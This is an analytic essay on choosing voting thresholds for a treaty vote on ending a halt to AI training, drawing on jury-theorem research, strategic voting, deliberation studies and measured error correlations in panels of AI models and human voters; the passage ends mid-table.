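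A voter can learn something about the others' evidence without seeing it, by asking when its own vote would matter. The juror on the panel of nine who believes in guilt and votes to acquit reasons this way. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that this reasoning is a problem for Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that everyone votes sincerely. Even if all voters want the better alternative to win, sincere voting by everyone is not in general a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own vote.

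For the fifteen states, the problem depends on the voting threshold. Each row of this table assumes that fourteen states vote on their own evidence and split so that the fifteenth state's vote decides the outcome.

| Threshold (of 15) | Yes votes among the other 14 | Odds of safety if the last state's own evidence is favourable | Odds if it is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
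| 10 | 9 | 69 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 12 | 11 | 2,050 to 1 | 377 to 1 |
| 15 | 14 | 331,000 to 1 | 60,800 to 1 |

A state that requires odds of 50 to 1 that training is safe should vote no under simple majority even when its evidence is favourable, because the odds are then only 2.3 to 1. With a threshold of 12, it should vote yes even when its evidence is unfavourable, because its vote changes the result only if eleven others have found training safe. Only a threshold of 10 gives it a reason to vote in line with its evidence. That was also the best threshold in the first calculation for somebody with this view of the harms, because a rule that makes the best use of honest votes also gives voters a reason to be honest. But if some of the fifteen states require 5 to 1 and others 1,000 to 1, every threshold gives some of them a reason to ignore what they know.

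Unanimity is the extreme case. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of it surprised lawyers, who generally think that requiring a unanimous verdict best protects an innocent defendant. In their model, a juror's vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, which is strong evidence of guilt, so a juror with doubts has a reason to vote to convict anyway. If every doubter always did this, the other votes would carry no information. In equilibrium, doubters vote to convict just often enough that each is indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

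For fifteen states, let σ be the probability that a state with unfavourable evidence votes yes anyway, and let R be the number of times worse a false resumption is than a false prolongation. States with favourable evidence always vote yes. The balance then requires

((0.7 + 0.3σ) / (0.3 + 0.7σ))^14 = (7/3) · R

If the two errors are equally bad, σ is 0.86. Unanimity then lifts the halt on unsafe training 21% of the time and on safe training 52% of the time, compared with 5% and 95% for simple majority with sincere votes. Unanimity looks stricter but is worse on both counts. If a false resumption is 50 times as bad, σ falls to 0.41, and unanimity lifts the halt on unsafe training about once in 3,100 votes. That is rarer than the 0.37% under a threshold of 10, so the perverse result disappears for voters this cautious. However, the rate in the simple table was one in 70 million, and unanimity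 now lifts the halt on safe training only 5% of the time.

These results assume that voters hold independent private evidence, know one another's standards, care only about the outcome and do not speak before voting, and that anything short of unanimity counts as an acquittal. The last assumption does not hold for American juries, because in every state but one, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. Otherwise it hangs (Povilonis 2026).

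*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) includes mistrials in the model. A vote to convict then affects the outcome both when all the other jurors vote to convict and when they all vote to acquit, since in the second case it forces a mistrial. A juror who weighs both situations can have good reason to vote sincerely. The paper identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium, and under those conditions unanimity performs better than every other rule. This result does not extend to a vote on ending an AI halt, because a failed vote leaves the halt in place and a lone yes has no effect. Such a vote is therefore closer to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model than a real jury is. A treaty could imitate the jury by requiring unanimity to confirm the halt as well as to end it, with a new inquiry and a second vote whenever the states are divided.

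### Talking before the vote

Governments would also talk before voting, probably at length. Coughlan modelled this as a secret straw poll whose totals everyone sees before the real vote. If all the voters would want the same outcome given the same evidence, they report honestly and the problem disappears under any voting rule. No rule can make them all fully honest if their standards differ and everyone knows how.

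Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, looked for conditions under which jurors with different standards would report their evidence honestly. Each of their three jurors holds one piece of evidence. A cautious juror would convict only if all three pieces point to guilt, and a bold one would convict if any of them does. Under majority rule, a bold juror whose own evidence points to innocence can change the verdict with her report in two situations. If both colleagues are cautious and have seen signs of guilt, a lie gets her the conviction she wants. If both are bold and have seen signs of innocence, a lie convicts a defendant she would want acquitted. When she does not know her colleagues' standards, she has to weigh the chance of the first outcome against the risk of the second.

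If the evidence is right 70% of the time, then by their formula honesty is her best policy as long as the probability that each colleague is cautious is at most 57%. For a cautious juror, the mirror-image argument requires that probability to be at least 43%. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, the range widens to between 26% and 74%. So honest discussion is possible under majority rule, provided the jurors have good evidence and are quite unsure of one another's leanings.

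Under unanimity, discussion before the vote is never fully honest unless everyone is known to share the same preferences. Each juror can veto a conviction, so a juror who is eager to convict risks nothing by exaggerating. If her lie persuades the others and she then learns something that changes her mind, she can still vote to acquit. An eager government on a consensus council would be in the same position, because it could overstate the safety case and still use its veto later. Ulrich Doraszelski, Dino Gerardi and Francesco Squintani studied two voters under unanimity, the same size and voting rule as MIRI's proposed council. *Deliberative Voting* (2006), by Gerardi and Yariv, reports that these voters share only some of their information but are still better off than if they hadn't talked.

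Coughlan's negative result also depends on how one models evidence. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) use a model that accounts for whether the information is consistent, and find that a committee whose members have different standards can then pool all its information.

Gerardi and Yariv's own theorem poses the most difficulty for anyone choosing a threshold. They let voters communicate in any way, in public or in private, over any number of rounds. They prove that every threshold except the two that require unanimity, to convict or to acquit, allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. In a treaty among fifteen states, that covers every threshold from 2 to 14. The voters can settle the decision in discussion and then all vote for it. No single vote can then change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. Unanimity allows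 fewer outcomes because one dissenter can always block the agreed one.

The theorem identifies which outcomes are possible but does not predict which of them a group will reach, so a threshold might still influence the bargaining. It also allows voters to support an outcome they dislike just because their votes cannot matter, which is a difficulty. Gerardi and Yariv prove a stronger version that excludes such behaviour, but it requires that no juror be a blind partisan, determined to reach one verdict whatever the evidence. They think this reasonable for juries, because American courts question jurors beforehand and dismiss those who cannot be fair. Nobody could dismiss a sovereign state for bias, and with blocs like those in the first table, the threshold matters a great deal.

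### When the better outcome differs between states

So far, the same answer has been correct for every open-minded state. Suppose instead that each votes on whether resumption would be good for itself, and judges that with some competence. The Stanford entry traces this idea to the political scientist Nicholas Miller in 1986 and to List and Spiekermann in 2016. The group decision now counts as correct if it is better for most of the voters. Under assumptions much like Condorcet's, a majority vote becomes more likely to reach that decision as the group grows, even though each state considers only its own interest.

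If nine of the fifteen states would gain from resumption and six would lose, and each recognises its own interest 70% of the time, a simple majority votes for resumption about 64% of the time. With 193 states in the same proportions, the figure rises to about 89%. This could be called a jury theorem for self-interested states, and it may be the most realistic jury theorem available. But the larger vote is a more reliable guide only to whether more states would gain than lose. The votes are evidence about safety only to the extent that each state counts the danger as part of its own interest.

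Counting votes also leaves out how much each state gains or loses, as the entry points out. If nine states would each gain one unit from resumption and six would each lose five, a majority vote to resume leaves the group 21 units worse off. The right answer also depends on which states are members. If a treaty admits forty more countries, the vote covers a different set of interests, so its result is not a better estimate of the old answer.

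A mixture of common and private interests seems closest to the case of AI. If training would very probably end in disaster, every government is better off without it, and if it is plainly harmless, nearly every government would like the benefits. If the risk is moderate, countries with laboratories might think it worth taking while countries without them might not. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, analysed a majority vote of this kind, in which all voters agree at both extremes but, between them, half on average prefer one option and half the other.

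If the middle range has a probability of at least one third, then in the only equilibrium where both camps behave alike, everyone votes by camp and ignores the evidence. Even a very large electorate then fails to find the right answer in the extreme cases, where all voters would agree if they knew the facts. If the middle range is less likely, some voters use their evidence, but fewer and fewer do as the electorate grows.

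The cause is again the reasoning about decisive votes. A vote decides a fifteen-member ballot only if the other fourteen split seven to seven. If they voted on their evidence, such a split suggests a middling case. Interests conflict in middling cases, so each state votes for its own interest. Odora's formula implies that honest voting by fifteen members is an equilibrium only if the middle range has a probability of at most 1 in 17, or about 6%.

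This result may apply less to governments, because Odora's voters do not talk beforehand and each is uncertain which camp the others belong to, whereas governments would largely know. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had also shown in 1997 that, in a fairly general class of elections, large electorates with diverse preferences make full use of their information. Odora's model shows only that this does not always happen.

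### Votes against interest

An interested state's vote is still informative when it goes against what everyone expected. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this point to foreign policy, following Calvert's 1985 model of political advice. A leader learns more when an adviser who has always favoured intervention recommends against it than when a neutral adviser does.

A vote against a state's own interest can be much stronger evidence than an ordinary vote. Suppose a state that would lose from resumption votes yes 20% of the time when training is safe and 2% of the time when it is not. Its no vote barely changes the odds that training is safe, but its yes vote multiplies them by ten. Two independent yes votes from such states multiply the odds by 100, which is more than the 69 to 1 from ten yes votes among fifteen disinterested states. Likewise, a no vote from a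 country expected to profit from resumption can be as strong evidence as several ordinary no votes.

A treaty might use this by requiring some support from the states with most to lose. Suppose there are five of them, as just described, and resumption needs at least two of their votes. If training is unsafe, at least two vote to resume 0.38% of the time, almost the same as the 0.37% for fifteen truth-seeking states with a threshold of 10. For a drafter who cares mainly about false resumption, that is a surprisingly good result from five biased voters. If training is safe, however, at least two vote to resume only 26% of the time, compared with 72% for the fifteen truth-seekers.

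Thompson makes a similar argument about the membership of the United Nations Security Council in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), which asks why powerful states seek the Council's approval for the use of force when they could act alone. The answer draws on research into committees of the American Congress. A committee gives the whole chamber credible information if its members' views are diverse and centred on those of the chamber, but not if its members are like-minded enthusiasts. The Security Council's fifteen members come from different regions and have different interests, so foreign governments and their publics can learn something about a policy's likely consequences from the Council's approval. They learn very little from the approval of a "coalition of the willing", because its members already wanted the policy. By this argument, a vote to resume by countries that all have large AI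 industries should not reassure anyone else, however large the majority.

Chapman (2007), in *International Security Institutions, Domestic Politics, and Institutional Legitimacy*, built a formal model of this argument to show how audiences respond to such decisions. Fey, Jo and Kenkel found errors in the model, solved it again, and concluded that an institution's policy position may have no relationship to its effect on public opinion. A corrected model can still have equilibria in which the public learns from the institution, but it need not have them. The odds above are independent of this dispute only because they are calculated from assumed voting behaviour for each state, which a full model would have to derive.

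The weak point is the assumption about how states vote. The tenfold effect depends on the loser very rarely voting yes when training is unsafe, so even a small chance that it has another reason to vote yes greatly weakens the effect. If there is a 5% chance that somebody has bought the vote, with a loan or a trade concession, say, a yes multiplies the odds that training is safe by 3.5. If the chance is 10%, it multiplies them by 2.4, about as much as the vote of a disinterested state of competence 0.7. A hidden interest has a similar effect. If there is a 10% chance that the supposed loser secretly expects to profit, and would therefore vote yes 98% of the time when training is safe and 80% of the time when it is unsafe, its yes multiplies the odds by 2.8.

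If a rule relies on votes against interest, a buyer also knows which votes to buy, since paying a state that would vote yes anyway changes nothing. Under the requirement of two votes from the five likely losers, the rate of false resumption rises from 0.38% to 4.1% if each of the five has an independent 5% chance of being bought. A single rich government that wants to resume would probably approach several at once. If there is a 5% chance that it buys all five, the rate is 5.4%.

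Discounting votes for interest works best when the interests are public, large and hard to offset with a payment. Fear of extinction might qualify, since it's hard to compensate a government for that, but fear of losing market share doesn't, because a share of the profits would make up for it. Disclosure rules in a treaty could help outsiders weigh the votes, but on this theory they would make discussion less frank. Coughlan's results and those of Austen-Smith and Feddersen imply that voters with known and differing leanings cannot be fully honest with one another before the vote. Austen-Smith and Feddersen themselves argue that making everyone declare their biases before a debate is inconsistent with getting them to share what they know.

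The governments that host frontier laboratories are likely both to know most about whether training is safe and to gain most from resuming it. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) study a leader who can consult an aligned but less informed adviser, a better informed but more biased expert, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may at first drop the aligned adviser, because the expert is more truthful when consulted alone. If the bias grows further, the leader stops consulting the expert. There is no general answer to how much bias is worth accepting for better information, and a treaty that gives every member one vote does not adjust for either.

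Domestic politics might restrain some governments. *The Informational Role of International Institutions and Domestic Politics* (2008) presents a model in which democratic leaders with private agendas can be forced to consult an international institution just as unbiased leaders would. But the model deals with democracies, and several of the countries whose votes on AI would matter most are not democratic.

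Theorists can also derive a voting rule from interests alone, without assuming that there is a correct answer. Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli did this for international organisations in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006). In their model, each country gains or loses from a proposed joint action, and nobody can force an outvoted country to take part. Majority rule therefore works only if countries value future cooperation enough to comply when they lose a vote. If they don't, unanimity is the best rule the organisation can sustain, because it never requires a country to act against its own interest.

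Applied to AI, Maggi and Morelli's reasoning supports requiring unanimity to extend a halt that would otherwise lapse, as in Finke's scheme. It does not support MIRI's consensus rule for lifting a halt, because the default is different. In Maggi and Morelli's setting, a failed vote leaves every country free to do as it likes. When a halt continues by default, a failed vote obliges the countries that wanted to resume to keep observing it, and with a threshold of 12 there could be eleven of them.

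## Measured errors in voting panels of AI models

Without a record of governments' past judgments, nobody can measure how strongly their errors are correlated. Panels of AI models are the nearest substitute. Developers already use them to check facts, review code and grade other models' answers, often by majority vote. Researchers can ask every model on a panel the same thousand questions with known answers, count how often the models err together, and work out which voting threshold would have done the least harm.

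### A shared factor

For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. Twenty were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from ten model families. The other eight came from eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model voted four times on whether to approve or reject each of 1,557 items. The items were claims to check against a piece of evidence, solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. Half of the maths solutions contained one planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the 357 programs contained a planted bug.

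Li and Hai describe the correlation with a model that banks also use for loans that default together. Each voter has a hidden score on each item:

score = √rho · W + √(1 − rho) · ε

W is a factor common to all the voters, such as a misleading phrase in the item, and ε is private to each voter. Both are draws from a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(x) be the probability that such a draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A voter judges correctly if its score is below Φ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p.

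As the panel grows, the private parts cancel out and the common factor remains. When W is so high that each voter is more likely wrong than right, a very large majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority's chance of error therefore approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √rho)

With p = 0.8 and rho = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84, dividing by √0.5 gives 1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is about 0.12. An infinitely large panel of voters who each err 20% of the time therefore still errs about 12% of the time. The panel's error stays above zero because W has no upper bound, so it sometimes pushes every voter's chance of being right below one half, as Dietrich and Spiekermann's difficult problems do.

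The rho in this formula is a latent correlation, meaning the correlation between hidden scores, and it is larger than the error correlation used so far. For voters who are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.5 produces an error correlation of about 0.29.

Li and Hai measured average latent correlations between open-weight models of different families of about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. The correlations varied widely between pairs of models. If each voter is right 80% of the time, correlations from the 5th to the 95th percentile would leave a majority vote among infinitely many voters with 21% to 90% of a single voter's error. Repeated votes from the same model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such votes barely improved on one.

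These results challenge even the more cautious jury theorems. In Dietrich and List's model, voters share their evidence but misread it independently. The AI models also shared their evidence, since each saw the same item, and in the maths and code tasks a careful reader could work out the right answer from the item alone. When the models erred, they misread sound evidence, and they tended to misread it together. If governments do the same, the earlier figures for fifteen states with shared evidence are too optimistic.

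### What correlation does to the best threshold

Li and Hai estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested voting thresholds on the other half. The panels had three to nine members, and a false approval was weighted from a quarter to four times as heavily as a false rejection. Simple majority produced an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. A threshold that took account of these weights but treated errors as independent reduced the loss to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it to 50.77.

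Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 40.9% of cases but supplied only about 18% of the total gain. The other 82% came from weighing how harmful each of the two errors is. This evidence suggests that a drafter with time for only one improvement on simple majority should settle how much worse a false resumption is than a false prolongation.

But that split holds for small panels and moderate costs, and it can reverse for a body of fifteen. The table applies Li and Hai's common-factor model to fifteen states, each with a competence of 0.7, and uses a latent correlation of 0.6 whether training is safe or unsafe.

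| Threshold (of 15) | False resumption, independent errors | False resumption, latent correlation 0.6 | Safe resumption passes, independent errors | Safe resumption passes, latent correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 26% | 95% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.37% | 18% | 72% | 65% |
| 12 | 0.009% | 11% | 30% | 54% |
| 14 | 0.00005% | 5% | 3.5% | 37% |
| 15 | about 1 in 70 million | 2.7% | 0.5% | 25% |

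Suppose safe and unsafe are equally likely beforehand, and a drafter thinks a false resumption is four times as bad as a false prolongation. If she assumes the models' errors are independent, she will choose a threshold of 9, but with the correlation the best threshold is 14. Her expected loss, counted as the chance of a false prolongation plus four times the chance of a false resumption, is 1.28 at a threshold of 8, 1.16 at 9 and 0.84 at 14. About a quarter of the improvement from 8 to 14 comes from weighting the two errors differently, and the rest comes from allowing for correlation. Never lifting the halt would give a loss of exactly 1, so a threshold of 9 is worse than keeping the halt in place without a vote.

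No threshold is acceptable to someone who thinks a false resumption is 50 times as bad as needlessly continuing the halt, because even 15 yes votes give odds of only about 9 to 1 that training is safe. The correlation also makes a high threshold less likely to block a safe resumption, because the states are more often right at the same time. At a threshold of 12 votes, a safe resumption passes 54% of the time, compared with 30% if the states' errors were independent.

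These figures may understate how often all the models are wrong at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the common-factor model, fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models, predicted about 2%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a unanimous error. If the excess over the prediction is real, it matters most for the highest voting thresholds, where a false resumption requires nearly every state to err together.

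Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by eight out of nine, as in Gunn and colleagues' line-ups. This can happen when voters' errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones. The average correlations they measured for the two kinds of item were nearly equal, so the effect may occur in particular panels but shouldn't be expected in all of them.

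### Nine models, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a second experiment, which used more familiar models. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The main test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models had an effective number of votes of about 2.2. Li and Hai's latent correlation of 0.6 would give voters as accurate as these an error correlation of about 0.40, almost the same as Kohli's figure.

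The panel's majority was right 72% of the time. Kohli simulated independent voters with the same error patterns, allowing for some items being harder than others, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added practically nothing. On two further sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

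A treaty could not assign the decision to the best model, because identifying that model required already knowing the correct answers. More elaborate ways of combining the votes did not bring Kohli's panel close to independent voting either. The best of the stable methods closed 11% of the gap, and most closed much less.

Kohli's findings on unanimity bear most directly on a treaty cautious enough to require a unanimous vote. The nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means different from what most of the 100 people said, which is a debatable standard for sentences on which people themselves disagree. But Kohli also tested the panel on pairs of chatbot answers with a more definite right choice, where its effective number of votes was 2.0.

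People seem less likely than these models to make the same errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would amount to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice the figure for the nine models. Kohli drew answers at random from the pooled human labels instead of following individuals, so the estimate could miss biases that particular people share. It is still a reason not to assume, without further evidence, that governments' errors have the models' correlation of 0.4.

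### Whether stronger models err more alike

Two large studies from 2025 suggest that more accurate models make less independent mistakes, so progress may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one time in three if they had been guessing. Models from the same company were more likely to agree on wrong answers, and so were accurate models from different companies.

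This measure shows that models share misconceptions, but it does not count how often they fail on the same question. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that better separates similarity from accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the paper counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar data for that training.

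Newer models show the same pattern, and also why a low correlation is not worth pursuing for its own sake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had an error correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker open-weight models. The weaker panel had twice as many effective votes (2.8 against 1.4), but much of its apparent independence came from careless errors, and its majority was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the stronger panel.

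On a second dataset, where the strong models were only slightly better individually, their advantage disappeared. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. The weaker models averaged 65% individually, and their majority vote was right 69% of the time. Independence can therefore make up for a small loss of competence, but not a large one. By the same reasoning, adding governments that cannot assess a safety case would do little to improve a treaty's votes, even if their mistakes were independent of everyone else's.

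There is at least one contrary result. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the deviations of the two best-performing models, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12) over 62 tasks, while those of the weaker models were strongly correlated. However, the study scored degrees of deviation instead of right and wrong votes, and one pair of models on 62 tasks is weak evidence against results from hundreds of models and thousands of questions.

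### From models to governments

The lesson that applies most securely to states is that voters who differ in origin can still fail on the same cases, so a drafter who assumes independence can choose the wrong threshold. Origin is also a poor predictor of whether voters make different errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Li and Hai found no reliable difference between pairs within a family and pairs across families after allowing for capability and task. A treaty that balanced regions or alliances to make votes independent could fail to do so for the same reason.

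The size of the correlation between models' errors does not carry over to governments. Governments have different institutions, informants and histories, which could make their errors less alike than those of models trained on much the same text. They also have national interests, which the models lack, so a vote on ending the halt would combine those interests with the shared error measured in the panels. Li and Hai could not estimate correlations for models that approved or rejected nearly everything, and a state that always votes no would pose the same difficulty.

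The other large difference is that Li and Hai set thresholds after hundreds of scored items, whereas a vote on resumption may take place only once. Even the threshold that ignored correlation relied on measured error rates, so a treaty drafter could not obtain the 82% of the gain just by agreeing on how bad each kind of error would be. A treaty body might create a substitute record by adapting the planted-bug test. It could give national testing teams AI systems with known hidden faults, ask each team separately whether the system is safe, and see which faults they all miss. This would measure the testers' competence and the correlation between their errors before a real vote depended on them, although faults that somebody knows how to plant may be easier to find than those of a real frontier system.

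How often the states split could also be a clue to their independence, even when the right answers are unknown. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent voters should split. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time will have at least two on each side in 61% of cases, although their majority is almost never wrong. Fifteen independent states of competence 0.7 would have at most one dissenter only 3.5% of the time, but with a latent correlation of 0.6 this would happen about 43% of the time. If practice votes were nearly always one-sided and the questions were not easy, the states would be either much more competent than assumed or much less independent.

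Governments' errors could also become correlated if they use the same few models to analyse the evidence. Two ministries that gave the same test reports to the same model would get nearly the same judgment, and using models from different suppliers would only partly solve this. Correlated errors may be especially likely in forecasting, which any judgment of future safety involves. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. None of these studies looked at which models governments use, so they cannot show how far shared models have already correlated governments' errors. A treaty could require each government to disclose which models it used, so that the others know when several votes rest on the same analysis.

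## Experiments with human voters

Unlike AI models, people voting on resumption can care about the outcome, guess how others will vote and argue beforehand. Economists and political scientists test how these differences affect voting with a simple game. A computer picks one of two answers at random and gives each participant a private clue that is right with a stated probability. The group then votes, and its members earn money if the decision is correct. The experimenters therefore know the right answer and what each voter knew, which nobody can know about a vote by governments.

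### A report that everyone reads

A joint scientific report is the obvious way to inform states before a vote. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) tested how shared information of this kind affects a group whose members also have information of their own. The experiment took place at the University of Edinburgh, with 309 people in committees of seven or fifteen. A computer hid a prize in a blue or a yellow box, and the committee chose a box by simple majority. Each member had a private clue that was right 65% of the time. Some committees also saw a public clue, in effect an expert's opinion, that was right 70% of the time. Each committee voted sixty times and learned the result after each vote.

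If all fifteen members follow their private clues, the majority is right 88.7% of the time. If they all follow the expert, it is right only 70% of the time. The best combined strategy is for each member to follow their own clue about 97% of the time when it conflicts with the expert, which raises accuracy to just 88.8%. So the expert adds almost nothing to the group's accuracy, despite being more reliable than any one member.

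The participants did nearly the opposite. In committees of fifteen, members whose clue conflicted with the expert's followed their own only 31% of the time, and the majority sided with the expert in every vote. These committees were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for committees of the same size without an expert. In committees of seven, which have less private information to lose, the expert made no significant difference. Sixty rounds of practice barely changed how people voted.

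Kawamura and Vlaseros used only simple majority, but their voting rates can be applied to other thresholds. The table shows the results for fifteen states, with "safe" and "unsafe" in place of the two boxes, if every state behaves like the average participant and would vote the same way whatever the threshold. Under simple majority, the success rates are 70% with the expert and 84% without, close to what the committees achieved.

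| Threshold (of 15) | False resumption, with expert | False resumption, without expert | Safe resumption passes, with expert | Safe resumption passes, without expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30% | 16% | 70% | 84% |
| 10 | 28% | 2.1% | 69% | 48% |
| 12 | 18% | 0.1% | 61% | 13% |

A threshold of 12 votes protects very well against an unsafe resumption without the expert, but rather little with one. If resuming is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, the odds that a resumption that reaches 12 votes is safe are about 124 to 1 without the expert and about 3 to 1 with one. The expert also makes a safe resumption much more likely to pass, so a drafter who worried mainly that the halt would never end might still want one.

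In the earlier model of shared evidence, states had only the common evidence. Here the voters also had private clues but mostly ignored them, partly because many did not see that fifteen votes based on those clues would together be more accurate than the expert. After the voting, Kawamura and Vlaseros asked some participants whether they would prefer a computer to cast all fifteen votes according to the private clues or according to the expert. Among those who had voted with an expert, only 40% chose the private clues. Even participants who understood the advantage of the private clues had little hope that their committee would act on it. Of those who gave the right answer both for this expert and for a less accurate one, only 29% thought that most of their committee would prefer the private clues to the better expert.

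Deferring to the expert is also hard to stop once everyone does it, because no single vote can then change the result and nobody gains by following a private clue. But some members of these committees did dissent, and Kawamura and Vlaseros calculate that, given how the others actually voted, a member who wanted the right answer should have followed the private clue.

How the committee received the expert's view made some difference. In one version, the experimenters mentioned it once at the start, as a 70% chance that the prize was in the blue box, and left it off the voting screen. Members whose private clue conflicted with the expert's view then followed their own clue 60% of the time, though the majority still went with the expert in 92% of votes. A public clue that was right only 60% of the time, and so less reliable than the private ones, had much less influence. People were apparently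 responding to the expert's greater accuracy and not just to the view being public.

For a treaty, following a joint report is most dangerous when the report is slightly more accurate than each government's own assessment but much less accurate than all of those assessments combined. A report that was right 95% of the time would be worth following. Governments could record their own assessments before the joint report circulates, which would at least preserve the information in them, although Kawamura and Vlaseros did not test this.

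### Counting one source several times

States may read many reports, several of which may draw on the same source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, a 2013 working paper that became a journal article in 2019, Enke and Zimmermann studied whether people allow for this overlap. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping information as independent.

Participants had to estimate a number using independent estimates from four computers, A to D. They saw A's estimate directly, but the other three reached them through intermediaries, each of which reported the average of A's estimate and one of the others. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others, since if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, that number must be 9. The correct answer is the average of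 the four original estimates, 7.75. Averaging the four visible numbers instead gives about 9.9.

Simple averaging gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The answer is only as precise as the average of 2.3 independent estimates, although the participant has the information from all four.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (fully corrects for the overlap) to 1 (ignores it). The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw the overlapping reports, and 0.05 among 47 others who saw the four original estimates. The median participant in the first group therefore gave A's estimate about half of the total weight. Tripling the payment for accuracy barely changed the median (0.65), and people did not improve over ten tasks. In a statistical model with two types of participant, about 17% of people were close to the correct method and the other 83% were close to ignoring the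 overlap completely.

In markets for assets whose value depended on the number, the same error made prices too high when A's estimate was high and too low when it was low. The traders who neglected the overlap most earned the least. Enke and Zimmermann also tried a more natural task, in which people read two newspaper articles about related forecasts by German research institutes and then estimated the country's economic growth. Many again failed to allow for the overlap.

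Governments could make this mistake on a large scale. Suppose five agencies publish reports that favour resumption, and all five rely on a single test that is right 70% of the time. Starting from even odds, the reports together justify odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, that resumption is safe. A ministry that treats them as five independent findings arrives at (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1. Those odds would be high enough for someone who thinks a false resumption is 50 times as bad as a false prolongation to vote for resumption. Raising the voting threshold would not correct the error if every ministry has read the same five reports and counted them the same way.

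In theory, correlation neglect can sometimes help. Kawamura and Vlaseros cite a model by Levy and Razin (2015) in which voters who underestimate the correlation between their own pieces of evidence may, as a group, make better use of information. For example, a state that demands odds of 50 to 1 might vote no every time if it counted its evidence correctly. If it overcounts, it votes yes when its evidence is favourable and no otherwise. This helps the group if other states rely on different tests, but not if they all rely on the same one.

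The bias at least seems easier to correct than deference to an expert. In a simpler version of the task, the median participant showed no neglect. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that most participants had the necessary computational skills but approached the problem wrongly, and that directing their attention to the overlap and the original estimates had large effects. This suggests an inexpensive treaty rule requiring every report submitted before a resumption vote to list the tests and data it shares with other reports.

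### When every sign points the same way

Shared faults can make a unanimous vote weaker evidence than a divided one, as in the police line-ups. Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2026) ran an experiment to test whether people notice this. Their paper, *Too Good to Be True*, has the same title as Gunn and colleagues' paper.

Fehrler and colleagues ran the experiment online, with people deciding alone or in groups of three. The truth was either red or blue, with equal probability. Normally, each of three draws showed the true colour with probability 0.6. But when the truth was one particular colour, there was a 50% chance that all three draws would show the wrong one. The participants knew these rules. A person deciding alone saw all three draws. Each member of a group saw one draw, chose whether to announce its colour, and then voted under simple majority. The plan registered in 2020 called for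 100 people in each individual version and 300 in each group version.

To apply this to a treaty, suppose that each draw is a test result that favours or opposes resumption, and that the common fault can occur only when training is unsafe. The table follows from the experiment's probabilities.

| Favourable results (of 3) | Chance that training is safe | Better decision | Decision of someone who treats the results as independent |
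|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | prolong | prolong |
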